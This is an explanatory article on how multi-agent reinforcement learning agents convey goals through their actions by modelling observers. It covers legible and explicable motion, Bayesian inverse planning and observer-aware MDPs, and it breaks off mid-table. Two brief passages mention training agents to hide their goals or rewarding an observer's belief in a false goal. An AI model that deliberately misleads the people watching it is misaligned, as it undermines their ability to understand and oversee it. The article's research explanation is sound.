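# How agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning communicate through their actions by modelling their observers

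## How an action can tell an observer what an agent wants

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents (programs or robots that choose actions) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Whether they cooperate or compete, agents often need information about one another, most often about each other's goals. An agent can send a message about its goal, but its actions are also evidence of that goal to any observer who watches them, whether a person, a teammate or an opponent. An agent that takes this into account can choose its actions partly to influence what an observer concludes.

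*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that approaches a crosswalk at the same time as a pedestrian. The car saves time if it drives up fast and brakes late, but the pedestrian may then feel unsafe. If the car slows down earlier, it loses a little time, but the pedestrian can see that it is going to stop.

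A smaller example puts numbers on this trade-off. Two robots, a leader and a follower, have to meet at one of two targets, A on the left or B on the right. Only the leader knows which one, so the follower has to guess from the leader's first move alone. The table gives the cost of the leader's whole trip for each first move, assuming it takes the best route from there.

| Leader's first move | Total cost if the target is A | Total cost if the target is B |
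|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 | 4 |
| Veer left | 5 | 7 |
| Veer right | 7 | 5 |

A leader that considers only its own trip goes straight whether the target is A or B, so the follower learns nothing about the target from watching. Veering left wastes 1 if the target is A and 3 if it is B, so a follower that assumes the leader avoids waste will take a left veer as a sign of A. The two robots don't have to agree on this beforehand, because even a follower that has never met this leader can work out the meaning by comparing the waste for each target. Bayesian inference can tell the follower how sure to be by weighing each goal by how well it accounts for the move.

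According to *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), a movement that communicates a goal has to be unpredictable in general, so that the observer looks for an explanation, and more predictable once the observer knows the true goal. The left veer meets both conditions because it surprises a follower who expects the most efficient move, and target A explains it better than target B does.

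### Values and learning

A task for one agent is usually described as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (here, where the leader stands), a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives after each action. A penalty is a negative reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. An MDP also has a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1. The leader's trip is short and certain to end, so γ can be 1.

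A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The table above lists action values with the opposite sign. With target A, and the best policy after the first move, Q is −4 for straight, −5 for left and −7 for right. With target B, it is −4 for straight, −7 for left and −5 for right. The two targets give two MDPs that differ only in where the trip ends, and the leader's private knowledge is which one it is in.

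An agent that knew all the probabilities and rewards could calculate these values. Reinforcement learning is for an agent that does not know them and has to estimate from experience. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds much of his account on Q-learning, a simple and widely used method. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in state s′, and corrects its old estimate:

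Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α is the share of the error that the agent corrects at each try. For example, veering left towards A might bring an immediate reward of −2, and the best continuation a further −3. If the leader starts with an estimate of 0, uses α = 0.5 and already knows the value of the new position, its first try moves the estimate to −2.5, its second to −3.75, and more tries bring it close to −5. For a single agent that sees the whole state, Q-learning converges on the right values as long as the agent explores enough and gradually lowers α. Larger problems need a neural network in place of the table of estimates. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, in whichever direction raises the return.

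### Several learners at once

The simplest approach is to let each of the two agents run Q-learning on its own experience and treat the other as part of the environment. Amato notes that this can perform well. It can also fail, as the leader and follower show. Suppose the follower has not yet learned to pay attention to the first move. Veering left then gives the leader a penalty of 1 and the team no benefit, so the leader learns to go straight. The follower then never sees a first move worth attending to. Both agents have learned correctly from their own data, but they are stuck with this outcome. If the follower had learned to respond to veers before the leader stopped making them, veering might have been worth the penalty.

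The value of an informative action depends on how the observer currently uses it, which changes as the observer learns. This is called non-stationarity. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) describes it as a moving-target problem and notes that the convergence guarantees for single-agent methods no longer hold when agents train separately. According to Amato, it is still an open question under what assumptions Q-learning converges with several learners, and what it converges to.

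In most team problems no agent sees everything, just as the follower does not know the target. Each agent must choose its actions based on its own history of observations, while the whole team receives one shared reward. The formal model of this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Partial views make exact solutions much harder to compute, with the time required rising from polynomial in the problem's size for an ordinary MDP to roughly doubly exponential for a Dec-POMDP in the worst case.

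The most common answer is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use any available information, including the true target and both agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts only on what it can observe. This makes learning more stable, because a value estimate that accounts for both agents' actions shifts less unpredictably when one agent changes. However, it does not give the follower the target once the robots are deployed. Wittner (2026) stresses in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that coordination under this scheme still relies heavily on efficient information sharing.

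### Messages, actions and what the observer does next

Explicit communication uses separate actions that serve only to convey information, such as a radio message or a driver's hand gesture. Implicit communication uses the actions of the task itself, such as braking early or veering left, or changes that an agent makes to the environment, as ants do with pheromones. The distinction is less sharp in the mathematics than in practice. Amato observes that one can always add the messages to the list of ordinary actions and subtract a penalty for sending them from the reward.

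He also reports that if messages are instant, noiseless and carry no penalty, agents can do no better than to share all their observations at every step. The leader would send "A" and go straight, for a penalty of 4. Veering left can be worth the extra penalty of 1 only where a channel is missing, unreliable or penalised. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) identifies the same condition in earlier planning research, which recommended goal-revealing actions for settings with no explicit means of communication. Most teams of agents built on large language models communicate explicitly by exchanging text, but *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes an experiment in which agents aligned their numerical strategies over repeated rounds solely through choices the others could observe.

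Wittner's review of 29 publications describes the drawbacks of implicit communication. The signals are often ambiguous, because an agent has to distinguish moves a teammate made to communicate from moves that were only part of the task. The resulting policies can also be worse at the task, because each action has to both serve the task and inform, so implicit methods often perform below explicit ones. Wittner cites only one reference for this comparison, so it should be read as a tendency rather than a measured gap. Implicit methods have the advantages of needing no bandwidth and scaling well to many agents.

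The value of a signal also depends on whether the observer acts on it. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, found that all the work they surveyed assumed a passive observer, which forms a belief but doesn't act on it. They contrast this with an active observer, which has its own goals and actions and may help or hinder. The follower is active, so the leader can calculate whether a signal is worth sending. If the follower thinks A and B are equally likely, and a wrong guess carries a team penalty of 6, going straight has an expected total penalty of 4 + 3 = 7. Veering left has a penalty of 5 if the follower reads the veer correctly, so the signal is worth sending. If the penalty for a wrong guess is only 1, the total for going straight falls to 4.5, and going straight is better. The two routes are equally good when the penalty for a wrong guess is 2.

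No such comparison is possible with a passive observer, so the designer has to decide how much task performance to give up for a clearer belief. Miura and Zilberstein knowingly accept this limitation. They write that a full multi-agent model lets an agent skip the signal when it would not help anyone, but that such models are notoriously hard to solve, and a simpler model may be enough when the two parties interact little.

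### Legible, predictable, explicable

Three words for behaviour that an observer can make sense of are easily mixed up.

Behaviour is legible if it lets an observer identify the agent's true goal early and correctly. If the leader's target is A, veering left is legible but going straight is not. Legibility matters mostly while the leader is still moving, because once it reaches A, anyone can see where it was going.

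Behaviour is predictable if an observer can foresee its next steps. Chakraborti and colleagues define this for an observer who already knows the goal, using the example of a robot that crosses a grid and cannot go backwards. The observer can foresee the rest of the path if the robot's first step leaves only one sensible route to the goal, but has to wait if it leaves two. Legible and predictable moves can easily differ. A follower who knew that the target was A would expect the leader to go straight, since that is the shortest route, and would be surprised by the left veer that helps a follower who doesn't know the target.

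Explicable behaviour matches what an observer expects of a purposeful agent. In another grid, the direct path runs close to a wall that the robot's protruding arm might hit, so the robot may do better to go round. An observer who does not know about the arm sees a pointless detour. The detour is therefore inexplicable, while the direct path is explicable even though it puts the arm at risk. This happens because the observer is wrong about what the robot is like, not because the observer is uncertain about its goal.

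These properties can conflict. If two routes to a known goal are equally short, both are explicable, but the observer cannot predict which one the robot will take. Miura and Zilberstein give an example that looks much like the leader's problem. In a maze with possible goals A and B, an agent bound for A first detours south to show that it is not going to B. The detour is legible, but it also takes the agent away from both goals and makes it look more like an agent that moves at random. When Miura and Zilberstein also rewarded the agent for avoiding that impression, it made a smaller detour.

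The literature uses these terms more loosely. Planning researchers who call plans "transparent" mean that they are legible, and some early papers used "explicability" and "predictability" for much the same aim. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) extends legibility to cover any uncertainty about the model a robot is working from, which includes its goal.

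### Where the work comes from

This subject draws on robotics, psychology and machine learning. In robotics, Dragan and colleagues published their first studies of legible and predictable motion in 2013. MacNally and colleagues extended legibility to task planning in 2018, and Miura and Zilberstein proposed a common framework for such planning in 2021. In psychology, Baker and colleagues published a study in 2009 of how people infer goals from movement. Related research on teaching examines how a teacher chooses examples for a learner who will reason about the choice. In cooperative multi-agent learning, Tan compared independent with cooperating learners in 1993, Bernstein and colleagues showed how hard the Dec-POMDP is to solve in 2002, and Foerster and colleagues had deep networks learn what messages to send in 2016. Strouse and colleagues brought goal-revealing action into reinforcement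 learning in 2018 with a method that trains an agent either to show its goal or to hide it.

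## How the observer's inference is modelled

To decide whether veering left is worth the penalty, the leader has to predict what the follower will conclude from the move. It does this with an observer model, which takes the moves the follower has seen and returns a belief about the target. The model usually uses Bayesian inverse planning, which works backwards from the observed actions to the goals that would explain them.

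### From a move to a belief

The modeller begins with a list of candidate goals, here the targets A and B. Each goal gets a prior, which is the probability the follower assigns it before the leader moves. If the follower has no reason to favour either target, both priors are 0.5. The model also needs a policy for each goal, so that the follower can compare how likely the leader's move would be if it were heading for A or for B. The follower then uses Bayes' rule to combine these likelihoods with the priors into a new belief about the leader's goal.

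The assumed policy can't be the optimal one. A leader that always took the best route would go straight for either target, so a left veer would have a probability of zero under both, and Bayes' rule would have nothing to work with. Observer models therefore assume that the agent usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones. The standard formula is the Boltzmann policy, also known as softmax:

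P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

Q_g is the action value when the goal is g, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent prefers better actions. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and at a very high β it almost always picks the best action. Some papers instead use a temperature T = 1/β.

With β = 1 and target A, the three terms exp(−4), exp(−5) and exp(−7) are about 0.0183, 0.0067 and 0.0009. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.71 for going straight, 0.26 for veering left and 0.04 for veering right. For target B, the figures for left and right change places. Once the follower has seen action a, it multiplies its old belief b in each goal by the probability of that action and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

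b′(g) = b(g) P(a | s, g) / Σ b(g′) P(a | s, g′)

| Leader's first move | Probability if the target is A | Probability if the target is B | Follower's belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Veer left | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Veer right | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

Going straight is the most likely move for both targets, and equally likely for each, so it leaves the belief at 0.50. Veering left is unlikely for both, but it is about 7.4 times as likely for A as for the other target, and the update depends only on this ratio. The new belief then serves as the prior for the next move. If that move also favoured A by a factor of 7.4, the belief in A would rise to 0.98. The result also depends on the initial prior, so a follower who began with a belief of 0.2 in A would end at 0.65 after one left veer.

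Raising β makes a leader bound for A less likely to veer left, but makes the veer stronger evidence for A when it happens. At β = 2, the leader veers left with probability 0.12, and a follower who sees the veer becomes 0.98 sure of A. At β = 0.5, the same veer raises the follower's belief in A only to 0.73. The value of β also depends on the units of the penalties, because doubling all the penalties has the same effect as doubling β.

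This follower is a literal observer. It assumes the leader is only trying to reach its target, so it treats the veer as a mistake. A pragmatic observer would consider that the leader might have veered for the follower's benefit.

### Other ways to calculate the belief

The Boltzmann policy requires the value of every available action for every candidate goal. That is easy with three moves, but a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways. For robot motion, Dragan and colleagues used a rule in 2013 that needs only path costs. It takes the cost of the path so far plus the cheapest way to finish, and compares this total with the cheapest path from the start:

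P(g | path) ∝ P(g) exp(−(cost so far + cheapest cost from here to g)) / exp(−cheapest cost from the start to g)

For the left veer, the total is 5 against 4 if the target is A and 7 against 4 if it is B, which again gives a belief in A of 0.88. The two calculations agree because the example is symmetric. Suppose the leader had a fourth move with a total cost of 4 for A and 9 for B. A leader bound for A would then be less likely to veer left, and the Boltzmann calculation would give a belief of 0.81. The cost-ratio rule would still give 0.88, because it doesn't include the alternative moves. It also ignores the route taken so far, because the cost of that route is the same for every goal and cancels out. A robot that looped around before reaching a point therefore produces the same belief as one that went there directly.

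*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) deals with plans made of separate steps, such as fetching a key and opening a door. For each goal, an ordinary planning program finds the lowest-cost plan that fits the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that does not. The more the first plan costs compared with the second, the less likely the goal. In the two-robot example, this difference is 1 for A and 3 for B, which a logistic function with β = 1 turns into a belief in A of 0.85. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method accepted only goals for which the observed actions lay on an optimal path, so it would have ruled out both A and B as soon as the leader veered.

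The method uses an unmodified planner and works even if the observer missed some of the agent's actions. However, Ramírez and Geffner assume that actions have deterministic effects and that both the agent and the observer have complete information. Planners that allow for uncertainty and hidden information can be used instead, but they can handle only much smaller problems.

With enough data, a designer can model the observer's inference without planning by training a recurrent neural network to turn a sequence of observed actions into a probability for each goal. The network carries a summary of earlier steps forward as it processes each new one. It needs no assumption about rationality and can learn habits that a Boltzmann policy would treat as noise. But it needs many recorded examples labelled with the true goal, and it may fail on layouts or behaviour unlike those in its training data.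 Simulated agents are an easy source of labelled examples because their goals are known, but a network trained only on them may infer people's goals incorrectly.

### Using one's own policy as the model

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018), an agent that has learned to pursue every candidate goal uses its own policy to infer the other player's goal. The policy is a network that takes the state, the agent's own goal and an estimate of the other player's goal, and returns a probability for each action. To interpret a move, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts the estimated goal, usually ten times per step, to make the observed move more probable. The agent acts on the single most likely goal, so its decision doesn't reflect how sure it is of that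 goal.

In one of their three games, two players collect coins of three colours. Each player has a secret colour, and their shared reward rises with each coin collected in either secret colour and falls with each coin in the third. Agents that used their own policy as the model of their partner collected clearly more coins of the partner's colour than of the third. Other agents had networks trained to predict the partner's next move. These predictions were right about half the time, but the agents collected the partner's colour and the third colour equally often. They could partly predict the partner's moves without learning its secret colour.

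Across the three games, the self-modelling agents inferred the right goal in about 60–80% of episodes. In a competitive game over scarce ingredients, they won about 75–80% of matches against agents without such a model. They lost by a wide margin to agents that were given the opponent's true goal, so better inference would have helped them considerably.

The method depends on the other player behaving much as the agent would in its place. In the third game, one player has to hold a switch down to open a door while the other walks through to its goal. An agent that had learned only one of these roles would have no useful policy for interpreting a player in the other, so each agent first had to learn both. The advantage over the other methods was smaller in this game. Raileanu and colleagues also report longer training times. They leave play with unfamiliar partners to future work, so their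 results don't show how well an agent using the method would interpret a person.

### How closely people's judgements match

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals as the Bayesian model predicts. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move across a grid with a wall and three marked goals, A, B and C, and rated how likely each goal was at several points along the dot's path. When the wall was solid, a path round it left people unsure between A and B. When the wall had a gap that gave a shorter way to B, people rated B lower after seeing the same path, because a dot bound for B would have gone through the gap. They were comparing the path with one the dot had not taken, as an observer does in inverse planning.

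The experimenters compared people's average ratings with four observer models, all based on a Boltzmann policy. One assumes a single fixed goal, as the two-robot example does. Another lets the goal change along the way, and another allows for a stop at a subgoal. The simplest uses only the last move and favours whichever goal the dot moved towards. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched example paths and predicted which of two routes the dot would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

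| Observer model | Goal judged during the path | Goal judged in hindsight | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Some form of inverse planning fits people's judgements very well in every experiment, but which form fits best depends on the task. The fixed-goal model does worst throughout, and it can account for a detour only as noise. In the third experiment, the dot repeatedly detoured through the same spot, and people took this as a sign that it wanted to go there. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen so far.

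The last-move model does almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because the two make the same predictions on most paths. They differ when the latest moves are ambiguous but the earlier path is not. In those cases, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the dot had gone round the wall instead of through the gap, while the last-move model gave the two about equal ratings. Early signalling therefore depends on followers remembering more than the last move. Otherwise, the leader's veer to the left would stop indicating its target as soon as its next step suited both targets.

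The best-fitting β also varied. It was 0.5 for judgements in hindsight, 2 for judgements made partway along the path and 5 for predicted routes. Baker and colleagues link the low value partly to their instructions, which told participants that scientists were unsure how the moving figures chose where to go. A designer therefore can't apply one value of β from this study to every observer.

Modelled inferences also match people's judgements in a more complicated task. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 120 people watched animations of a human and a robot fetching one of four coloured gems, passing keys and unlocking doors for each other. Half the participants also saw an instruction from the human to the robot, such as a request to unlock the blue door. The model treats the pair as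 a single agent with a shared plan and a Boltzmann policy, and uses the language model GPT-3 to estimate how likely the instruction is under each plan. Its inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.96 when both had the instruction and at 0.93 when both had only the actions.

The instruction mainly helped people infer the goal sooner. Before seeing any movement, they gave the true gem an average probability of 0.51 with the instruction and 0.23 without it, which is close to chance among four gems. By the last judgement, the figures were 0.94 and 0.92. Actions alone eventually revealed the goal almost as well as words and actions together, but a teammate who needed the information early would have done much better with the words.

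Ying and colleagues used β = 1, and the fit remained good over a wide range of β values. They warn that people may deviate from the best plan in systematic ways that a Boltzmann policy doesn't describe. For instance, the model's inferences could go wrong when the human in the animation stood idle for a few extra steps. The high correlations in both studies are for averages over many people watching simple grids, and a single observer may reason quite differently from the average.

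### The agent's estimate of the observer's belief

An agent that chooses a signal has to reason about an observer who is reasoning about the agent, which is called second-order inference. If both see the same things, the agent can run the calculation above on its own moves and treat the result as the observer's belief. Otherwise, it has to leave out of the calculation what the observer can't see. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* discusses this step for planned actions, with a second-order model that links the robot's version of the task to the observer's.

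*Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer* (Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2018) gives an agent trained by reinforcement learning a model of what an observer infers about its goal. The model is called PublicSelf, after the psychological term for awareness of how one appears to others. The agent moves around a field with two apples and two pears, and its policy takes it to one kind of fruit. It sees the field from its own position, while an observer sees only the central part from a fixed viewpoint. The agent knows which area the observer can see. It begins with all possible arrangements of the fruit, more than 226 million on a coarse grid, and rules out only those that contradict what both of them have seen. It then calculates how likely its actions would be if its goal were apples and if its goal were pears. If it heads for an apple outside the observer's view, its estimate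 of the observer's belief stays at 50–50, although the agent can see where it is going.

To check these estimates, the researchers showed videos from the observer's viewpoint to 11 students, who rated the agent's likely intention frame by frame. They excluded two students who had treated the agent's random starting position as a clue. The model's estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.90 when the agent went directly to a visible fruit, but at 0.46 when it approached one kind of fruit and then turned away.

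Part of the gap came from how people explained the turn. Some thought that the agent hadn't noticed the fruit or had lost sight of it. The model couldn't make this inference because its rules for updating what the agent knows were fixed. Other participants began to doubt that the agent had any clear intention, and the researchers suggest that this may have led them to move their ratings back towards 50–50. Both reactions are problems for an agent that wants to communicate through unusual movements, because an observer may attribute those movements to ignorance or incompetence instead of a goal.

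Another mismatch arose when the agent left the visible area and three participants thought it was probably going for a pear. One of them explained that he could see an apple in the middle of the field, so the fruit elsewhere was more likely to be a pear. The agent had never seen that apple, so it could not anticipate this reasoning. Fukuchi and colleagues note that differences in information can make such errors unavoidable. The correlations are rough because the analysis included only nine people, but participants' reasons for their answers point to specific gaps in the model.

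### Observers who watch an agent learn

An observer may be watching a reinforcement learning agent that doesn't yet know how to reach its goal. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied what people infer in this situation. In the first part of the study, nine people thought aloud while watching a simulated agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes. The researchers counted 23 remarks about the agent's goals, 36 about its knowledge, 50 about how it made decisions and 18 about how it learned. One participant inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety.

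In a larger study, 34 people watched a cleaning robot learn to cross a room and a robot arm learn to push a box of medicine across a table. Their 816 written answers covered the same four themes. Remarks that the robot lacked knowledge were common early in training and had almost disappeared by the end. Participants were asked about each theme directly, so their answers can't show that they would have raised them all on their own. The open interviews are better evidence of what people raise unprompted, although questions about what was going on in the agent's "brain" may have encouraged them to describe the agent in human terms.

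A model that infers only goals can't represent an observer's inferences about what an agent knows. Suppose a robot that is still learning bumps into a vase. A person may conclude that the robot doesn't yet know about vases, but the model can only treat the collision as noise or as evidence that the robot wanted to go that way. The modeller could replace the list of goals with a list of combinations of goals and knowledge, such as "wants the exit and knows where the vases are" and "wants the exit but doesn't know", and apply Bayes' rule to those. Baker and colleagues outline a similar extension, in which the observer infers an agent's beliefs along with its goals. This requires planning for agents that see only part of their surroundings, which is too hard to do exactly, so they expect it would need approximations.

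## Planning for what the observer will believe

Using an observer model, the leader can predict that veering left will raise the follower's belief in A to 0.88. To use this prediction, the leader has to compare whole routes by the beliefs they produce and weigh those beliefs against each route's length. Researchers first worked out how to do this for robot arm movements, and later for tasks in which an agent chooses step by step and its actions can fail.

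### Legible motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) explain that legibility depends on an observer inferring the goal from the movement, while predictability depends on the opposite inference, from the goal to the movement. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare this difference to handwriting. People try to write legibly for others, but a friend who opened their diary would expect to find their everyday handwriting.

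The model gives each movement a cost C, such as its length, which represents what the observer expects the robot to keep low. The predictability score is exp(−C), so the lowest-cost movement is always the most predictable. For legibility, the model computes the share of all paths to a goal that begin with the part seen so far, weighting low-cost paths exponentially more than high-cost ones. Summing over all these paths is difficult, so the cost-ratio rule for robot motion keeps only the lowest-cost path in each sum.

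A legibility score can then average the belief in the true goal over the movement, with more weight on the early moments. Suppose the follower's belief in A after each quarter of the trip is 0.50, 0.50, 0.88 and 1 if the leader starts straight, and 0.88, 0.98, 1 and 1 if it veers left. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the straight trip scores 0.63 and the veer 0.95. Predictability ranks the trips the other way round, because the straight trip's score of exp(−4) is about 2.7 times the veer's score of exp(−5).

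To generate a legible movement, the robot starts with an ordinary one and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. If it is reaching for the right-hand of two objects, its hand swings out further to the right. Earlier programmers added this kind of exaggeration manually, using principles from animation, but here it results from raising the score.

The score keeps rising as the exaggeration grows. If a very wide sweep to the left had a total cost of 9 for A and 15 for B, the cost-ratio rule would give a belief in A of 0.998, compared with 0.88 for a simple veer. But a person might conclude that the robot was broken or going somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how unpredictable a movement may become, and they call this limit a trust region. In their studies with novice users, optimising within the limit made the movements significantly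 more legible. Beyond it, the movements became confusing, and users were significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

Experiments by Dragan and colleagues also supported the prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict. The 2014 article reports tests in which the moving figure was a simulated point, a two-armed robot or a human. Dragan and Srinivasa do not settle how a robot should balance the two properties in a given situation.

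### The observer-aware MDP

A robot arm can usually carry out its planned path, but an agent whose actions may fail has to choose again after each outcome, and the observer's belief also depends on those outcomes. Miura and Zilberstein proposed a way to balance legibility against task reward under this uncertainty in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*. Their later framework, the observer-aware MDP (OAMDP), also covers other effects an agent may want to have on an observer.

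An OAMDP has eight parts, ⟨S, A, T, γ, ι, Θ, B, R⟩. The first five come from an ordinary MDP: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the initial state ι. The other three bring in the observer:

- Θ is the set of types the agent might have, such as its possible goals or abilities.
- B is the observer model. It takes a history, meaning all the states and actions so far, and returns a probability for each type.
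- R is the reward. It depends on the state, the action and the belief that B returns.

For the leader, Θ contains the targets A and B, and the function B is the follower's Bayesian calculation. The belief in an OAMDP is therefore the observer's. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the belief is the agent's own, because the agent is unsure of the state and updates its belief from what it observes. The leader knows its target and keeps track of what the follower believes.

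B can be any function of the history, including the cost-ratio rule or Ramírez and Geffner's method. But an arbitrary function might need a separate entry for every history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. Miura and Zilberstein therefore assume a Bayesian observer for most of their results. If this observer sees where the agent ended up but not which action it attempted, the model adds up the probabilities of all the actions that could have led there. This matters in their maze because the agent slips to each side of its intended direction with probability 0.15.

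*Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) defines the reward as a weighted average of task reward and belief reward. Equivalently, the reward is the task reward plus w times the belief reward, where w is the legibility weight. At w = 0, the agent is rewarded only for its task.

### What different rewards produce

For legible behaviour, the belief reward can be minus the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the truth. If the target is A, certainty is the point (1, 0). The follower's belief is (0.5, 0.5) after a straight move, which is 0.71 away, and (0.88, 0.12) after a left veer, which is 0.17 away. The veer raises the belief reward by 0.54 but lowers the task reward by 1. If only the belief after the first move counts, the leader veers when the weight w is above about 1.86. If the same difference lasted for two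 steps, half that weight would be enough.

Miura and Zilberstein show what this reward does in a task with lettered blocks. The robot has to build a stack that spells ARMS, but the observer thinks the word might be RAMS. Every action has a cost of 1, and each block the robot puts down has a 0.1 probability of falling onto the table. The lowest-cost policy starts by unstacking the S, which is also a lowest-cost first step towards RAMS, so it doesn't help the observer tell which word the robot is spelling. The most legible policy starts by putting R on top of A. After that, spelling RAMS would cost more than spelling ARMS, so an observer who expects the robot to keep costs low will favour ARMS.

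An explicable agent should look as if it has some purpose, even if the observer can't tell which. To encourage this, the designer adds a type that acts at random and penalises the agent for the observer's belief in that type. Suppose the follower assigns a prior of one third to each of A, B and a random leader that picks each of the three moves equally often. If the leader goes straight, the belief in the random type falls to 0.19. If it veers left, that belief rises to 0.53 and the belief in A is 0.41. An explicable leader therefore goes straight. The random type works much like a trust region, since it gives the observer another explanation for a move that is too strange.

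To show what it can do, an agent needs a reward for making the observer believe it is capable. In a variant of the blocks task, the observer doesn't know whether the robot can handle block R, which has an unusual shape. The observer model assumes that picking up R has a cost of 3 for an incapable robot, instead of 1. The robot therefore begins by picking up R and putting it down again, although this doesn't help build the stack. It might keep doing this if it were rewarded only for the belief in its ability, so Miura and Zilberstein combine this reward with the one for explicable behaviour. Rewarding the robot when the observer believes it has a false goal would produce deception instead.

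The most legible policy depends on the set of types as much as on the reward. When a pedestrian doesn't know whether an approaching car is aware of them, the most legible policy for an aware car is to brake immediately until it has stopped. In another version, the types differ in whether the crosswalk is close to the pedestrian or so far away that the car does not need to slow down. If it is far away, the most legible policy is to accelerate, because a car that would soon have to stop would gain little by accelerating.

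### Why the usual solution method fails

Value iteration, a standard method for solving an MDP, stores one number for each state and repeatedly recalculates it from the immediate reward and the numbers for the possible next states. This works only if the reward does not depend on how the agent reached its current state, but in an OAMDP it does. Suppose the leader can reach the same square by going straight or by veering left and coming back. The follower's belief in A may be 0.50 in the first case and well above that in the second, so the same action in the same square earns different rewards, and one number for the square cannot be correct for both paths.

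The cost-ratio rule avoids this problem because the belief depends only on the present position, not on the route so far, so value iteration would work. A Bayesian observer's belief does depend on the route, but the agent can treat each combination of state and belief as a single state. The next belief depends only on the present belief and the latest step, so the reward no longer depends on anything earlier. However, there may be almost as many of these combined states as there are histories. With three possible moves per step, ten steps allow 59,049 sequences of moves.

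POMDP solvers also handle huge numbers of beliefs. Many represent the value of a belief by a set of linear functions, which works because the reward in a POMDP is linear in the belief. Rewards based on a belief's distance from the truth are not linear, so these solvers can't be used directly.

Miura and Zilberstein proved that this difficulty cannot be avoided in general unless every problem in a large class called PSPACE can be solved quickly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. They showed that deciding whether an agent facing a Bayesian observer has a policy that reaches a given value within a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE because a program can work through the tree of possible futures one branch at a time. It is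 complete because a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE, and no such method is known.

The proof of completeness uses the observer's belief as a memory. It starts from a logical formula in which the agent sets some variables to true or false and chance sets the others. Each variable has its own type, and setting a variable to false reduces the belief in that type to zero. After the last variable, the belief records every choice, and the reward is 1 if those choices make the formula true. Deciding whether the agent can always achieve this is PSPACE-complete. Finding the agent's best policy is still NP-hard even if the agent has to ignore the history and nothing happens by chance.

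An agent can search for a good policy without proving that it is the best. UCT, a widely used search method, simulates many possible futures from the present situation. At each decision, it chooses the action with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new situation, UCT continues with a simple policy, here the best one for the task alone. It then uses the result to update the estimates for the actions that led there.

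Miura and Zilberstein compared UCT with AO*, an exact search method, on the maze, blocks and crosswalk problems. AO*, limited to 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory, failed to solve some instances, including the legible maze and the crosswalk where the car may not be aware of the pedestrian. UCT, with up to 100,000 simulations, found better policies than the task-only policy in every problem except a maze with a reward for explicable behaviour, where the task-only policy was already the best. The scores came from the same observer model that the planner used, so they show that the search works but not that people would understand the behaviour.

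### What the model leaves out

The OAMDP is a simplified form of the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. In an interactive POMDP, each agent is unsure about the state of the world and about the other agent. It assigns probabilities to possible models of the other agent, which may contain a model of the first agent, and so on to a fixed depth. An interactive POMDP can represent a follower who responds during the trip and a leader who takes those responses into account. Miura and Zilberstein describe the complexity of solving such models as doubly exponential in their size, and show that five assumptions reduce an interactive POMDP to an OAMDP.

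| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
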